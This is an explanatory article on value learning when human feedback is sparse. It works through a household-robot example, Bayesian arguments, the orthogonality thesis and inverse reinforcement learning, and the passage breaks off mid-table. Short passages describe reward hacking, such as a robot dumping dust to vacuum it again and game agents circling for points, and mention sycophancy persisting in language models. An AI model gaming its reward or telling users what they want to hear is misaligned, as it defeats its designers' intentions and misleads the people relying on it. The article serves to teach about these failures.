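# Value learning with little human feedback and mostly environmental signal

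## Agents, rewards and where human values come in

Value learning is the problem of getting an artificial agent to learn, from evidence, the goals that people intend it to have. The problem exists because nobody can write those goals down in full. An agent is a program or robot that repeatedly acts and observes what happens, and people want much more from it than they would put in an order. Someone who asks a robot to fetch a parcel, for example, also wants it not to frighten the dog or leave the front door open. An agent's "intended values" are everything the people responsible for it want it to pursue and avoid, including what they did not think to say.

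Developers of language models have mostly relied on large amounts of human evidence, first human writing and then human judgments about which of a model's answers are better. An agent that learns by acting can keep producing new experience for as long as it runs, but the people around it have limited attention. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such agents. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by Silver and Sutton, defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns to achieve a goal by trial and error. This definition assumes that the goal already exists, but it is not obvious where the goal comes from if people tell the agent very little.

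Suppose a household robot takes a million steps in its first fortnight in a house, where a step is one small movement and one look at the result. Its owner sends it twenty messages in that time. At one step a second, the robot runs for about eleven and a half days, so it gets a message roughly every fourteen hours of running. The robot has to cross the living room to reach its charging dock, and a vase stands on the direct route. The owner would be upset to lose the vase, but none of her messages mentions it because it never occurred to her that she needed to.

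### The loop of state, action and reward

Reinforcement learning treats the robot's fortnight as a repeating loop. At each step the world is in some state, which includes where the robot is, how much charge it has and whether the vase is in one piece. The robot takes an action, the state changes, and the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image, which usually shows only part of the state. It also receives a reward, which is a single number. Environmental signal is everything the robot observes by acting that no person supplied as a judgment of its behavior, such as the battery reading or the sound of the vase breaking.

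The reward function is the rule that produces the reward, and it is distinct from the environment, although the two are easy to confuse. In an Atari game it is nearly part of the environment because the score is on the screen, but a living room has no score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the distinction explicit by describing the agent's world as a standard decision problem without the reward function. The user's intentions then have to reach the agent by a separate route. The paper defines a solution as behavior that accords with those intentions, and adds that the environment alone does not determine what that behavior is.

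A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It takes what has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Training changes the policy so that it collects more reward, and "more" has to mean more over time, or the robot would never cross a room to reach anything. The usual measure is the discounted return:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + γ³ rₜ₊₄ + …

Here rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t, rₜ₊₂ is the one after that, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward loses one per cent of its weight for each step of delay. A γ closer to 1 gives more weight to later rewards, while a γ of 0 means that only the next reward counts.

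The agent cannot see its future rewards, so it learns to estimate them. A value function gives the return the agent can expect, on average, from a given state if it keeps following its policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | the state at time t is s]

The value of a state should equal the next reward plus γ times the value of the next state. After each step, the agent compares its estimate of the state's value with this sum and moves the estimate slightly towards it. Over many trips across the room, the reward for reaching the dock raises the estimates for earlier states, one at a time from the dock back to the doorway, until the robot can use them to choose which way to turn at the doorway.

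Despite its name, a value function predicts future reward, and it reflects human values only if the reward function does. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for everything else, with γ at 0.99. The direct route takes ten steps and knocks over the vase on the fifth, while the detour around the vase takes fourteen. From the doorway, the direct route has a return of 0.99⁹, about 0.914, and the detour has a return of 0.99¹³, about 0.878. A robot with a perfectly accurate value function therefore takes the direct route and breaks the vase, because the reward function doesn't penalize breaking it.

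The gap between the routes is also small, so a penalty of 0.04 for breaking the vase, a twenty-fifth of the reward for arriving, would be enough to make the robot go around it. Somebody has to supply that penalty or give the robot a way to work it out.

### How a person's intentions reach the agent

There are six main channels through which people pass on what they want.

| Channel | What the person does | In the robot's house |
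|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Says what to do | "Charge yourself before dinner." |
| Demonstration | Does the task for the agent to learn from | Steers the robot to the dock by remote control |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two attempts | Prefers the quiet route to the fast one |
| Rating | Scores one attempt | Gives a trip three stars out of five |
| Correction | Stops or changes an action | Turns the robot back at the edge of the rug |
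| Written reward function | Sets a scoring rule in advance | One point for arriving at the dock |

The first five are human feedback, which is information that a person gives on purpose to guide the agent. A person has to be able to do a task to demonstrate it, so, as Leike and colleagues point out, an agent that follows demonstrations seldom gets much better than its teacher. To give comparisons or ratings, a person only has to recognise a good result. Leike and colleagues explicitly assume that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If they are right, a person's judgments can train a reward model, which is a learned reward function. The reward model then scores the steps that no person looked at.

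The written reward function differs from the other channels in that a programmer writes it once, before the robot has done anything, and it then scores all million steps. In one sense, it takes far less human effort than any other channel. But it covers only what the programmer had in mind when writing it, and a programmer who had never seen the living room could reasonably write "one point for arriving at the dock".

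Human feedback is sparse when it covers only a tiny share of what the agent does. This is easily confused with "sparse reward", an older and better-known difficulty in reinforcement learning, where the reward function almost always returns zero. A standard example is a program learning the board game Go, which gets no reward for a couple of hundred moves and then a win or a loss. Learning is slow because the program has to work out which moves led to the result, but the goal is clear, since winning is exactly what the designers want.

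If the household robot gets a point for every gram of dust it picks up, its reward is dense, because it gets useful information at almost every step. Its human feedback is still sparse, at twenty messages in a million steps. Better exploration and better value functions help with sparse reward, but they don't help with the vase, because this robot already gets enough reward to learn quickly, and that reward only measures dust.

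The dust counter is a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for intended values that can fail to match them. One such mismatch is reward hacking, where an agent scores well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. For example, the robot might empty its bag onto the carpet and vacuum up the same dust again.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure that can occur even when the reward function is fine. The agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but differs from it in new situations. If the dock always stood under a window while the robot was learning, the robot may have learned to head for windows instead of the dock, and this won't become apparent until the owner moves the dock.

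Reward alone often doesn't distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Leike and colleagues compare two famous examples of surprising behaviour. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in the program's favour. Trained agents also tend to exploit bugs in their simulators. In both cases, an optimiser found a high-scoring action that its designers did not foresee. People welcome Move 37 but object to the exploits because of what they intended the agents to do, which the score does not record. Designers can't simply penalise everything unexpected, because unexpected solutions are a large part of the reason for using reinforcement learning.

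### How lopsided the ratio already is

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language a computer can check, is a real example of learning from far more environmental data than human data. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. According to Silver and Sutton, it started from around a hundred thousand formal proofs that human mathematicians had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more, about a thousand for each human proof, by interacting with a proving system.

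The comparison with the robot is loose. A whole proof holds far more information than a message about dinner, and the human proofs are human data more than human feedback, since mathematicians presumably wrote most of them for purposes other than steering a program. The ratio is harmless in AlphaProof's case because the checker supplies a verifiable reward, one that an automatic check computes, and a valid proof of the stated theorem is very nearly all that anybody wants from the system. The robot's owner has no such checker for her living room. We can therefore learn a good deal from the thousand-to-one ratio in mathematics about how far an agent can get on its own experience, but much less about whether it would pick up anyone's unspoken wishes along the way.

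Designers have two separate reasons to use ratios like this. The first is that feedback takes human time. Leike and colleagues observe that deep reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience, sometimes weeks of real-time play for a single Atari game, so asking a person to comment on every interaction is usually impractical.

The second argument is about what an agent can learn, and it would hold even if human attention were unlimited. Silver and Sutton object to what they call human prejudgement, where an expert scores an agent's proposed action before seeing its effects in the world. They argue that an agent trained this way cannot discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They propose taking rewards mostly from measurements of the world, with users determining which measurements count through their reactions.

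Their objection is strong when a person is judging methods but weaker when a person is judging goals. A rater who marked down Move 37 would have made AlphaGo worse. The robot's owner, however, may not know how best to plan a path through a cluttered room and still be the only authority on whether the vase matters. Leike and colleagues make the same distinction between learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. Experience can replace most human input on how to achieve a goal, but this does not mean it can replace human input on what the goal should be. The two are hard to separate when a task is so complex that people can judge neither the method nor the outcome.

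### Who is building such agents in 2026

The two researchers who wrote the essay now run companies devoted to the idea. David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, left Google DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London start-up, in January 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe. The UK government's British Business Bank invested $20 million and lists Nvidia and Google among the other investors. By September, Silver had hired six senior colleagues with the title of cofounder, four of them from DeepMind.

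Ineffable's stated mission is to "make first contact with superintelligence". The law firm Goodwin (2026), which advised one of the lead investors, describes the planned system as a "superlearner" that "discovers all knowledge directly through its own experience", from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs. Taken literally, this means the system would use less human data than AlphaProof, which began with the hundred thousand proofs.

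Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found modern reinforcement learning, announced Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. The two had been working at Keen Technologies, the AI company of games programmer John Carmack. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". Oak Lab's long-term goal, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*, is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. No funding figure for Oak Lab has surfaced to compare with Ineffable's.

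Sutton and Javed have their own reason for wanting agents that never stop learning, which they call the big world hypothesis. It holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that whatever an agent has learned is an approximation it must keep updating. Sequoia Capital's interview page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* gives their goal as agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". If they are right, the owner of a household robot has a further difficulty, because her twenty messages would have to guide a robot that keeps changing after she sends them, in rooms that neither of them has seen yet.

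Silver and Sutton accept in their essay that agents which act on their own for long periods give people fewer opportunities to step in, and therefore require "a high bar of trust". Among other safety benefits, they expect that an agent which keeps learning could notice when its behaviour is causing people concern or distress, and change it. In the living room example, the robot would learn from the owner's face only after the vase had fallen.

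## Why facts about the environment do not settle what to value

By the end of its fortnight, the household robot knows the living room well. It knows that the vase falls when something bumps it and that a broken vase stays broken, but it doesn't know that its owner would mind. A longer fortnight might seem to be the cure, but a short argument from probability theory suggests otherwise:

1. Acting in an environment teaches an agent what follows from what, that is, which action in which state leads to which next state.
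2. What follows from what does not depend on what people want. The vase breaks just as easily whether its owner loves it or has been meaning to throw it out. The agent's observations are therefore equally probable under every hypothesis about intended values.
3. Evidence that is equally probable under every hypothesis favors none of them. The agent's beliefs about intended values therefore stay where they started, however much it explores.

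The last step is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. Let R be a candidate reward function, meaning one complete hypothesis about what the owner wants, and let D be everything the robot has observed. The prior, P(R), is the robot's degree of belief in R before it sees D. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability of seeing D if R is correct. By premise 2, the likelihood is the same number c for every candidate, so:

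P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / Σ P(D | R′) P(R′) = c P(R) / c Σ P(R′) = P(R)

The sums run over all the candidates R′, whose priors add up to 1. The c cancels, and the robot is left with its prior.

The likelihood is constant because the probability of D, a record of states and actions, does not depend on the owner's wishes. That probability is the product of the probability that the robot picks each action given what it has seen so far and the probability that the world then moves to the next state. The argument also requires the robot's prior to treat physics and wishes as unrelated. If its designers had built in the assumption that people care more about fragile things than sturdy ones, the robot would learn something about values from every breakage, but only because of that assumption.

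A reward that comes from a sensor doesn't solve the problem. The dust counter gives the same readings whether or not the owner cares about dust. The programmer's decision to reward dust collection was evidence about what people want, but the robot received that evidence only on its first day, and later readings add nothing to it, however many there are.

### What a value learner needs from its designers

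Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes an agent for which all this matters directly. Instead of maximizing whatever reward it receives, Dewey's "value learner" spreads its belief over many possible utility functions and revises that belief as it goes. (A utility function, here, scores a whole history of actions and observations, where a reward function scores one step.) The post *Value learners & wireheading* restates the rule by which such an agent chooses. It looks through every possible future history and picks the action with the highest expected utility, using the beliefs about utility functions that it would hold if that future came to pass. In symbols, after a history h, an action a is worth:

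Σ P(h′ | h, a) × [ Σ P(U | h′) U(h′) ]

The outer sum runs over complete future histories h′, and the inner sum runs over candidate utility functions U. The agent can improve its estimate of P(h′ | h, a) with practice, since that probability depends on how the world works. But the designers have to supply P(U | h′), which is a rule about what counts as evidence of value. If the observations are equally probable under every U, then P(U | h′) equals P(U), and the inner sum is a fixed average of all the candidates. The agent pursues that average for as long as it runs and gets better at doing so.

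This doesn't always lead to bad behavior. Suppose the robot starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the owner would put a penalty of 0.1 on breaking the vase and a 50% chance that she wouldn't mind. Its expected penalty is 0.05, which is more than the 0.04 needed to make the detour worthwhile, so it goes around the vase even though nobody has mentioned it. A robot that starts out at 10% instead has an expected penalty of 0.01, so it drives straight ahead and breaks the vase. Even if both robots have explored the room equally thoroughly, they behave differently because somebody gave them different priors.

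### How many answers the owner would have to give

Suppose everything the owner wants comes down to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether she minds losing the vase and whether the robot may enter the bedroom while she is asleep. Ten questions have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and each set corresponds to a candidate reward function. If the robot starts with no reason to favor any candidate, it gives each one a probability of 1/1,024, and observing a million transitions does not change those probabilities.

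Each correct answer from the owner halves the list of 1,024 candidates, so one answer leaves 512 and ten leave one. No set of nine yes-or-no questions could guarantee finding the right candidate, because nine answers can form only 512 patterns. The robot therefore lacks ten bits of information, where a bit is the information in one error-free answer to a question whose two answers were equally likely.

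People make mistakes, though, and a mistaken answer costs more than one might expect. In his textbook on information theory, MacKay (2003) gives the formula for the capacity of a yes-or-no channel, which is the most information that each answer can reliably carry if a fraction f of the answers are wrong at random:

C = 1 − [ f log₂(1/f) + (1 − f) log₂(1/(1 − f)) ]

When f is 0.1, C is about 0.53 bits per answer. An error rate of one in ten therefore removes nearly half the information, because the robot can't tell which answers are wrong. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that reliable communication above capacity is impossible, so the robot needs at least 19 answers to receive ten bits reliably (10 / 0.53 ≈ 18.8).

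A real owner would need to give more than 19 answers. If the robot asks each question once, it has about a 35% chance of getting all ten right. If it asks each one three times and goes with the majority, it uses 30 answers and its chance rises to about 75%. Asking five times takes 50 answers and raises the chance to about 92%. Engineers have much more efficient codes for disk drives, but those codes combine several questions into one. The owner would have to answer questions such as whether she minds an odd number of the following four things, and she would surely get those wrong more than one time in ten. Repetition also doesn't help if she misunderstands a question in the same way every time.

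If each of the owner's twenty messages carried one answer of this quality, together they would carry about 10.6 bits. That is barely enough for ten questions even in theory, and a robot in a real house faces far more than ten. But a sentence can carry much more than one bit. "Don't touch anything on the shelves" settles dozens of questions at once for a robot that already understands the words.

### Why the agent may need less

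The robot can act well without knowing exactly what the owner values, because many reward functions have the same best actions. In this room, it goes around the vase whether the penalty for breaking it is 0.04 or 40, so it doesn't need to learn how upset she would be. If three of the ten questions concern a garden that the robot cannot reach, the 1,024 candidates fall into 128 groups with different best actions, and correct answers to the other seven questions are enough to identify the right group.

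Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general result along these lines. Their agent first explores with no reward at all and builds a model of how the world responds. It uses the model to choose pairs of behaviors that differ in ways its earlier pairs did not cover. People then say which behavior in each pair they prefer, and the agent fits a reward function to their choices and plans with it. The proof assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the situation, with unknown weights. To get within ε of the best achievable return, the agent needs a number of human comparisons that grows roughly as:

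κ²d² / ε²

Here κ measures how hard it is to recover rewards from noisy preferences. The formula for the number of human labels does not include the number of states in the world. An earlier algorithm, which required human labels throughout its exploration, needed a number of labels that also grew with the square of the number of states. With the newer method, if the house is bigger but the ten questions stay the same, the robot has to explore more but the owner has no extra work.

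The result has two limits. The factor κ can grow exponentially with the largest possible total reward, so the guarantee may require an enormous number of comparisons in practice. The designers also have to list the features beforehand, and if the list does not capture whether the vase is intact, the robot cannot learn to value an intact vase from any number of comparisons.

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) shows most clearly what the robot gains from exploring alone. It gives an algorithm that explores without a reward and collects a single dataset. From that dataset, an agent can compute a near-optimal policy for any reward function specified afterwards, even one chosen by an adversary. This takes more exploration than an agent needs if it knows its reward in advance, by a factor of up to roughly the number of states. The same fortnight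 of data would therefore be useful whether the owner wants the vase protected or smashed. Jin and colleagues also remark that learning the reward is typically not the statistical obstacle, but this applies to settings where the agent observes a reward as it visits each state. In the owner's living room, the robot observes no reward for respecting her wishes.

### People are part of the environment

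The argument is most vulnerable at premise 2, because in a real house the probability of the robot's observations depends on what the owner wants. She steps carefully around the vase, for example, which she would be less likely to do if she didn't care about it. Her footsteps count as environmental signal because she isn't judging the robot when she does this. Since their probability depends on her wishes, the likelihoods differ between candidates, the c no longer cancels, and the robot's beliefs can change. People's behavior and the way they arrange their belongings provide some evidence of their values, though it is ambiguous.

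This objection succeeds, so the argument holds in full only for environments, or parts of environments, that people's wishes have not influenced, such as an untouched seabed or a physics simulator used for training. Even in the house, the robot can learn from footsteps only if it already assumes some connection between what people do and what they want. This assumption is part of Dewey's rule of evidence, and someone or something still has to provide it.

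Knowing what someone wants also does not make an observer want it. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, Steven Byrnes gives the example of a man called Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer learns something about Ahmed's goals and beliefs, that he gets ice cream after a few minutes, and that nobody minds. These facts give her no reason to join the queue unless she already likes ice cream. Similarly, hunters work out what an animal wants in order to kill it.

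The example feels odd because most people respond to Ahmed with more than a list of facts. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives, which make fitting in with others rewarding in itself. A reinforcement learning agent has no such drive unless its reward function provides one, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that does.

His point is about motivation, so it doesn't support premise 2. Ahmed's place in the queue is in fact good evidence about what Ahmed wants. The point about motivation shows that an agent could pass the owner's ten-question test perfectly and still break the vase. Dewey's design avoids this, at least on paper, because the value learner acts on whatever it comes to believe about the utility function. An agent that maximizes a dust counter has no such link between its beliefs and its goals.

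### Whether intelligence brings good goals with it

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the best-known denial that a clever enough agent would close this gap by itself. His orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may lack the memory for complicated goals, or a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be unintelligent, which might not stay intelligent for long.

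The thesis is close to David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but Bostrom's argument does not depend on that view. Even if beliefs could motivate by themselves, the thesis would hold if an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override that motivation. Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in any richer sense, using a character invented by Derek Parfit. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except those on future Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. He may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

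The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which pairings of intelligence and goal are possible in principle. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) separates a strong version, in which nearly every pairing is possible in any given environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing is possible in at least one environment. Its counterexamples refute only the strong version. A forum post, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, argues that one defense of the thesis addresses only a needlessly strong opposing view, that all superintelligences designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. The criticism is fair, because showing that a brilliant agent with terrible goals is possible does not show that anybody is likely to build one. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) concludes that good goals "will not emerge automatically"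 as a system gets smarter. Supporting that conclusion requires evidence about how people build agents, as well as the thesis.

Critics have focused on that question of likelihood. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, discusses two of their arguments. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that humans can ask whether their goals are worth having, so an agent that reasons better than humans in every domain should be able to as well. Peter Railton suggests that sensitivity to evidence and sensitivity to moral considerations may develop together, and cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. Dung replies that both arguments concern the ability to reason about morality. An agent that wants only paperclips might write excellent ethics papers and still have no motive to change its goal, since changing it would usually mean fewer paperclips. This reply to Railton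 seems incomplete, because his suggestion is about what normally develops along with intelligence, and showing that an exception is possible does not rule that out.

Dung's better evidence comes from reinforcement learning. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function, provided the reward isn't too sparse. Systems pursue even badly written reward functions very competently. For example, some game-playing agents circle indefinitely because doing so scores points. Dung leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could also produce broad, real-world ability. Silver and Sutton suggest that a single measured quantity might be enough, because even a simple goal can require many skills in a complex world. If they are right, broad ability places little constraint on goals, and the orthogonality thesis describes their kind of agent rather well.

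### Learners that start from human text

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models. A language model learns to continue human writing, and people mostly write what their readers will find acceptable. The model therefore learns values and knowledge together. If a prompt asks for a design that maximizes paperclip production, the model proposes machinery and materials and never mentions using people as raw material.

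He also argues that an intelligence with a separate goal could not work at all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible 500-word answers to a question, far too many for any computer to score against a utility function. He says humans and language models cope because their many learned values lead them directly to what is relevant. The search problem is real, but it doesn't follow that only human values can narrow the search. AlphaGo could not examine every line of play either, and it narrowed its search with a learned policy and value function aimed only at winning at Go.

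The first half of his case is consistent with the argument from likelihood. A model that has read many novels predicts that people will be upset about broken vases, so it would never have started with 1,024 equally probable candidates. Its prior came from human beings. Byrnes agrees that such models are a special case, because a model trained on text that sees the letter "a" come next learns to produce an "a" in that position. Observing people therefore directly trains it to behave like them. A robot that watches its owner walk around a vase gets better at predicting her, but this doesn't change how the robot itself moves.

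We can learn how well a prior from text holds up under later training only by testing trained systems. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out that sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear, has persisted in language models even as they have become far more capable. Heylighen himself warns that forcing a model to maximize a single measure would encourage it to exploit loopholes and set aside the values it had absorbed. His reassurance is therefore weakest for agents that learn mostly from environmental reward.

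### If moral truths are there to be found

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. A realist can accept the derivation from Bayes' rule but deny that learning what to value requires new observations. Mathematicians learn new theorems by thinking alone, and perhaps a good enough reasoner could learn what is worth valuing in the same way. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) names Parfit and Peter Singer as philosophers who hope for something like this, and groups Bostrom with Hume.

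Moral realism alone is not enough to make a machine behave well. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists two more requirements. Any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to discover the moral truth, and discovering it must compel the agent to act on it. The second requirement is known as moral internalism. He calls the three claims together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is skeptical of it, but he concedes that his case against it is slightly circular, because he assumes that an agent can have stable final goals, an assumption the Tall Order would undermine.

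Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, which would make the true figure lower.

Dung also argues that internalism would not help even if it were true, because it is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, a strict internalist would conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but that conclusion would not prevent the killing. Bostrom makes a related point, that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp moral facts fully. These replies show that realism doesn't guarantee a well-behaved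 machine, but they don't rule out that moral insight would have some influence on one, and a realist could reasonably hope that it would.

The hope is of limited use to the robot's owner, though. Morality may well require the robot to respect her wishes about her belongings. A robot that worked this out by reasoning alone would have learned something important, but it would still have to find out whether she wants to keep the vase.

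## Inferring values by watching people act

The robot can watch its owner instead of waiting for her to mention the vase. She crosses the living room several times a day, stepping around the vase each time. Over two weeks, the robot might see a hundred of these walks but receive only twenty messages. The walks take none of her attention because she would make them anyway. To learn from them, the robot needs an assumption about how her wishes affect her behavior.

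Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that works with such assumptions. Reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a high return under a given reward function, while IRL starts from behavior and searches for a reward function. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. The learner knows the possible states and actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the discount factor γ. It observes a person's policy π, or a sample of the paths that π produces. It must find a reward function R for which no policy has a higher return than π.

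Copying the owner would be simpler, but it would not help much because she walks, usually to the sofa, and the robot has to drive to its dock. If the robot can infer that she minds losing the vase, it can use that knowledge on routes she never takes. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes a similar reason from Ng and Russell, that a reward function often describes behavior much more compactly than a policy does.

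Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the test that R must pass when it depends only on the state:

Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)  for every state s and action a

V is the value function of the observed policy under the reward function R. R passes the test if the action the person chose leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. A reward of zero everywhere passes for any behavior, because every state then has a value of zero. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

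### Modeling a person who makes mistakes

People make mistakes, so there may be no sensible reward function that makes their behavior optimal. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) introduced the most widely used solution, maximum causal entropy IRL, in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. It treats people as "noisily rational", meaning that they usually choose good actions but sometimes choose bad ones, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Gleave and Toyer (2022) derive the method in full in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The method has four steps.

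1. *Assume a noisily rational policy.* The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

   π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and continuing from there, and V(s) is the value of being in state s.

2. *Compute those values with the soft Bellman equations.* For a candidate reward function R:

   Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
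   V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The second line sums over actions. An ordinary planner would use the largest Q, but here the log of the summed exponentials serves as a softened maximum and makes the action probabilities add up to 1. The learner starts at the end of the task and works backwards.

3. *Score the candidate by its likelihood.* This is the probability that a person with reward function R would have done what the learner saw. In logarithms, it is the sum of log π(a | s) over the observed steps, plus terms for the physics, which don't depend on R.

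4. *Adjust the reward function to raise the likelihood.* Suppose R is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps walked and whether the vase broke. The direction of steepest improvement is then the observed total of each feature minus the total that the model predicts. If the model breaks more vases than the person does, the learner makes breakages more costly, solves the soft Bellman equations again and repeats.

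With a weighted sum of features, the procedure converges on the best-fitting weights. The method's name comes from a second justification. Among the many policies that match the observed feature totals, it picks the one with the most random actions (the highest entropy), so that it assumes as little as possible beyond the data. "Causal" means that each action may depend only on what the person knew at the time. Gleave and Toyer show that a simpler version without this restriction goes wrong when outcomes are uncertain, because it models people as if they could choose how chance events turn out.

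Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum causal entropy IRL on a simulated helicopter. They recorded five short flights in which a noisy controller tried to hover, then learned a cost function from them. A margin-based method produced a controller that flew badly, because no cost function made those noisy flights optimal. The controller from maximum causal entropy IRL did at least as well as the recorded flights, and often better.

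### What one detour is worth

Suppose the owner can reach the sofa in four steps by going straight through the vase, or in six by going around it. Her reward is −1 per step, with no discounting. The robot considers two hypotheses about her: either she is indifferent to the vase, or breaking it would reduce her total reward by 10. Gleave and Toyer prove that when each action has only one possible outcome, the soft Bellman equations make the probability of a whole path proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

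| Hypothesis | Total for direct path | Total for detour | Probability of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is indifferent | −4 | −6 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.12 |
| Breaking the vase costs 10 | −14 | −6 | e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁴) ≈ 0.9997 |

The owner takes the detour. If the robot thought the two hypotheses equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the second one a probability of 0.9997 / (0.9997 + 0.12), or about 89%. A second detour would raise this to nearly 99%, if she made a fresh choice rather than following a habit.

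Even a robot with an unhelpful prior changes its behavior. If it starts out 10% sure that she cares, the expected penalty for breaking the vase is 1, which is less than the two steps it would save, so it goes straight through. After seeing her take one detour, it is 48% sure, which raises the expected penalty to 4.8, so it goes around.

This calculation is a small example of Bayesian IRL, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of settling on one. That makes it attractive for a robot that should track its own uncertainty. But the method takes a great deal of computation when there are many candidates, and Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had only demonstrated it in fairly simple environments.

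Maximum causal entropy IRL returns a single best fit, which can be odd when data are scarce. Let c be the unknown penalty for breaking the vase, so that the detour has probability 1 / (1 + e²⁻ᶜ). If the owner takes the detour on nine trips and walks through the vase on the tenth because she is in a hurry, the best fit is c = 2 + ln 9, about 4.2. If she takes the detour on all ten trips, there is no best fit, because every increase in c makes the data slightly more probable. The estimate then grows without bound unless the designers add a prior or penalize large weights.

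All these numbers assume that the rationality parameter β, which multiplies the values inside the exponential, is 1. At β = 0 the owner chooses at random, so both hypotheses give the detour a probability of one half and the robot learns nothing from watching her. At a very high β an indifferent person would almost never walk two extra steps, so a single detour is nearly conclusive evidence that the owner is not indifferent.

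### Reward functions that behavior cannot separate

The two hypotheses about the vase make different predictions, but plenty of other reward functions make identical ones. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data could single it out, or at least single out a set of equivalent functions. The best-understood obstacle is potential shaping. Give every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with zero for states where the task ends, and define a new reward:

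R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose a rug on the detour has a potential of 5. With γ = 1, the new reward function adds 5 when the owner steps onto the rug and subtracts 5 when she steps off, so the detour still totals −6. However long it watches, the robot can't tell whether her reward function includes these changes, but it doesn't need to, because they never affect which route is best.

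Adding a constant to every reward is harmless for the same reason if the task runs forever, because it amounts to giving every state the same potential. In a task that ends, it can change which behavior is best. For example, adding 2 to the reward for each step in the living room changes that reward from −1 to 1, so the owner should then prefer the longer walk.

For a noisily rational person in a known environment, potential shaping is nearly the whole of the ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem for rewards that depend on the state and the action, and *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it from finite lists of states to much more general ones. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what different kinds of data leave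 open, even in unlimited quantity:

| What the learner observes | What it still cannot determine |
|---|---|
| The policy of a perfectly rational person | Anything beyond which actions are best in each state |
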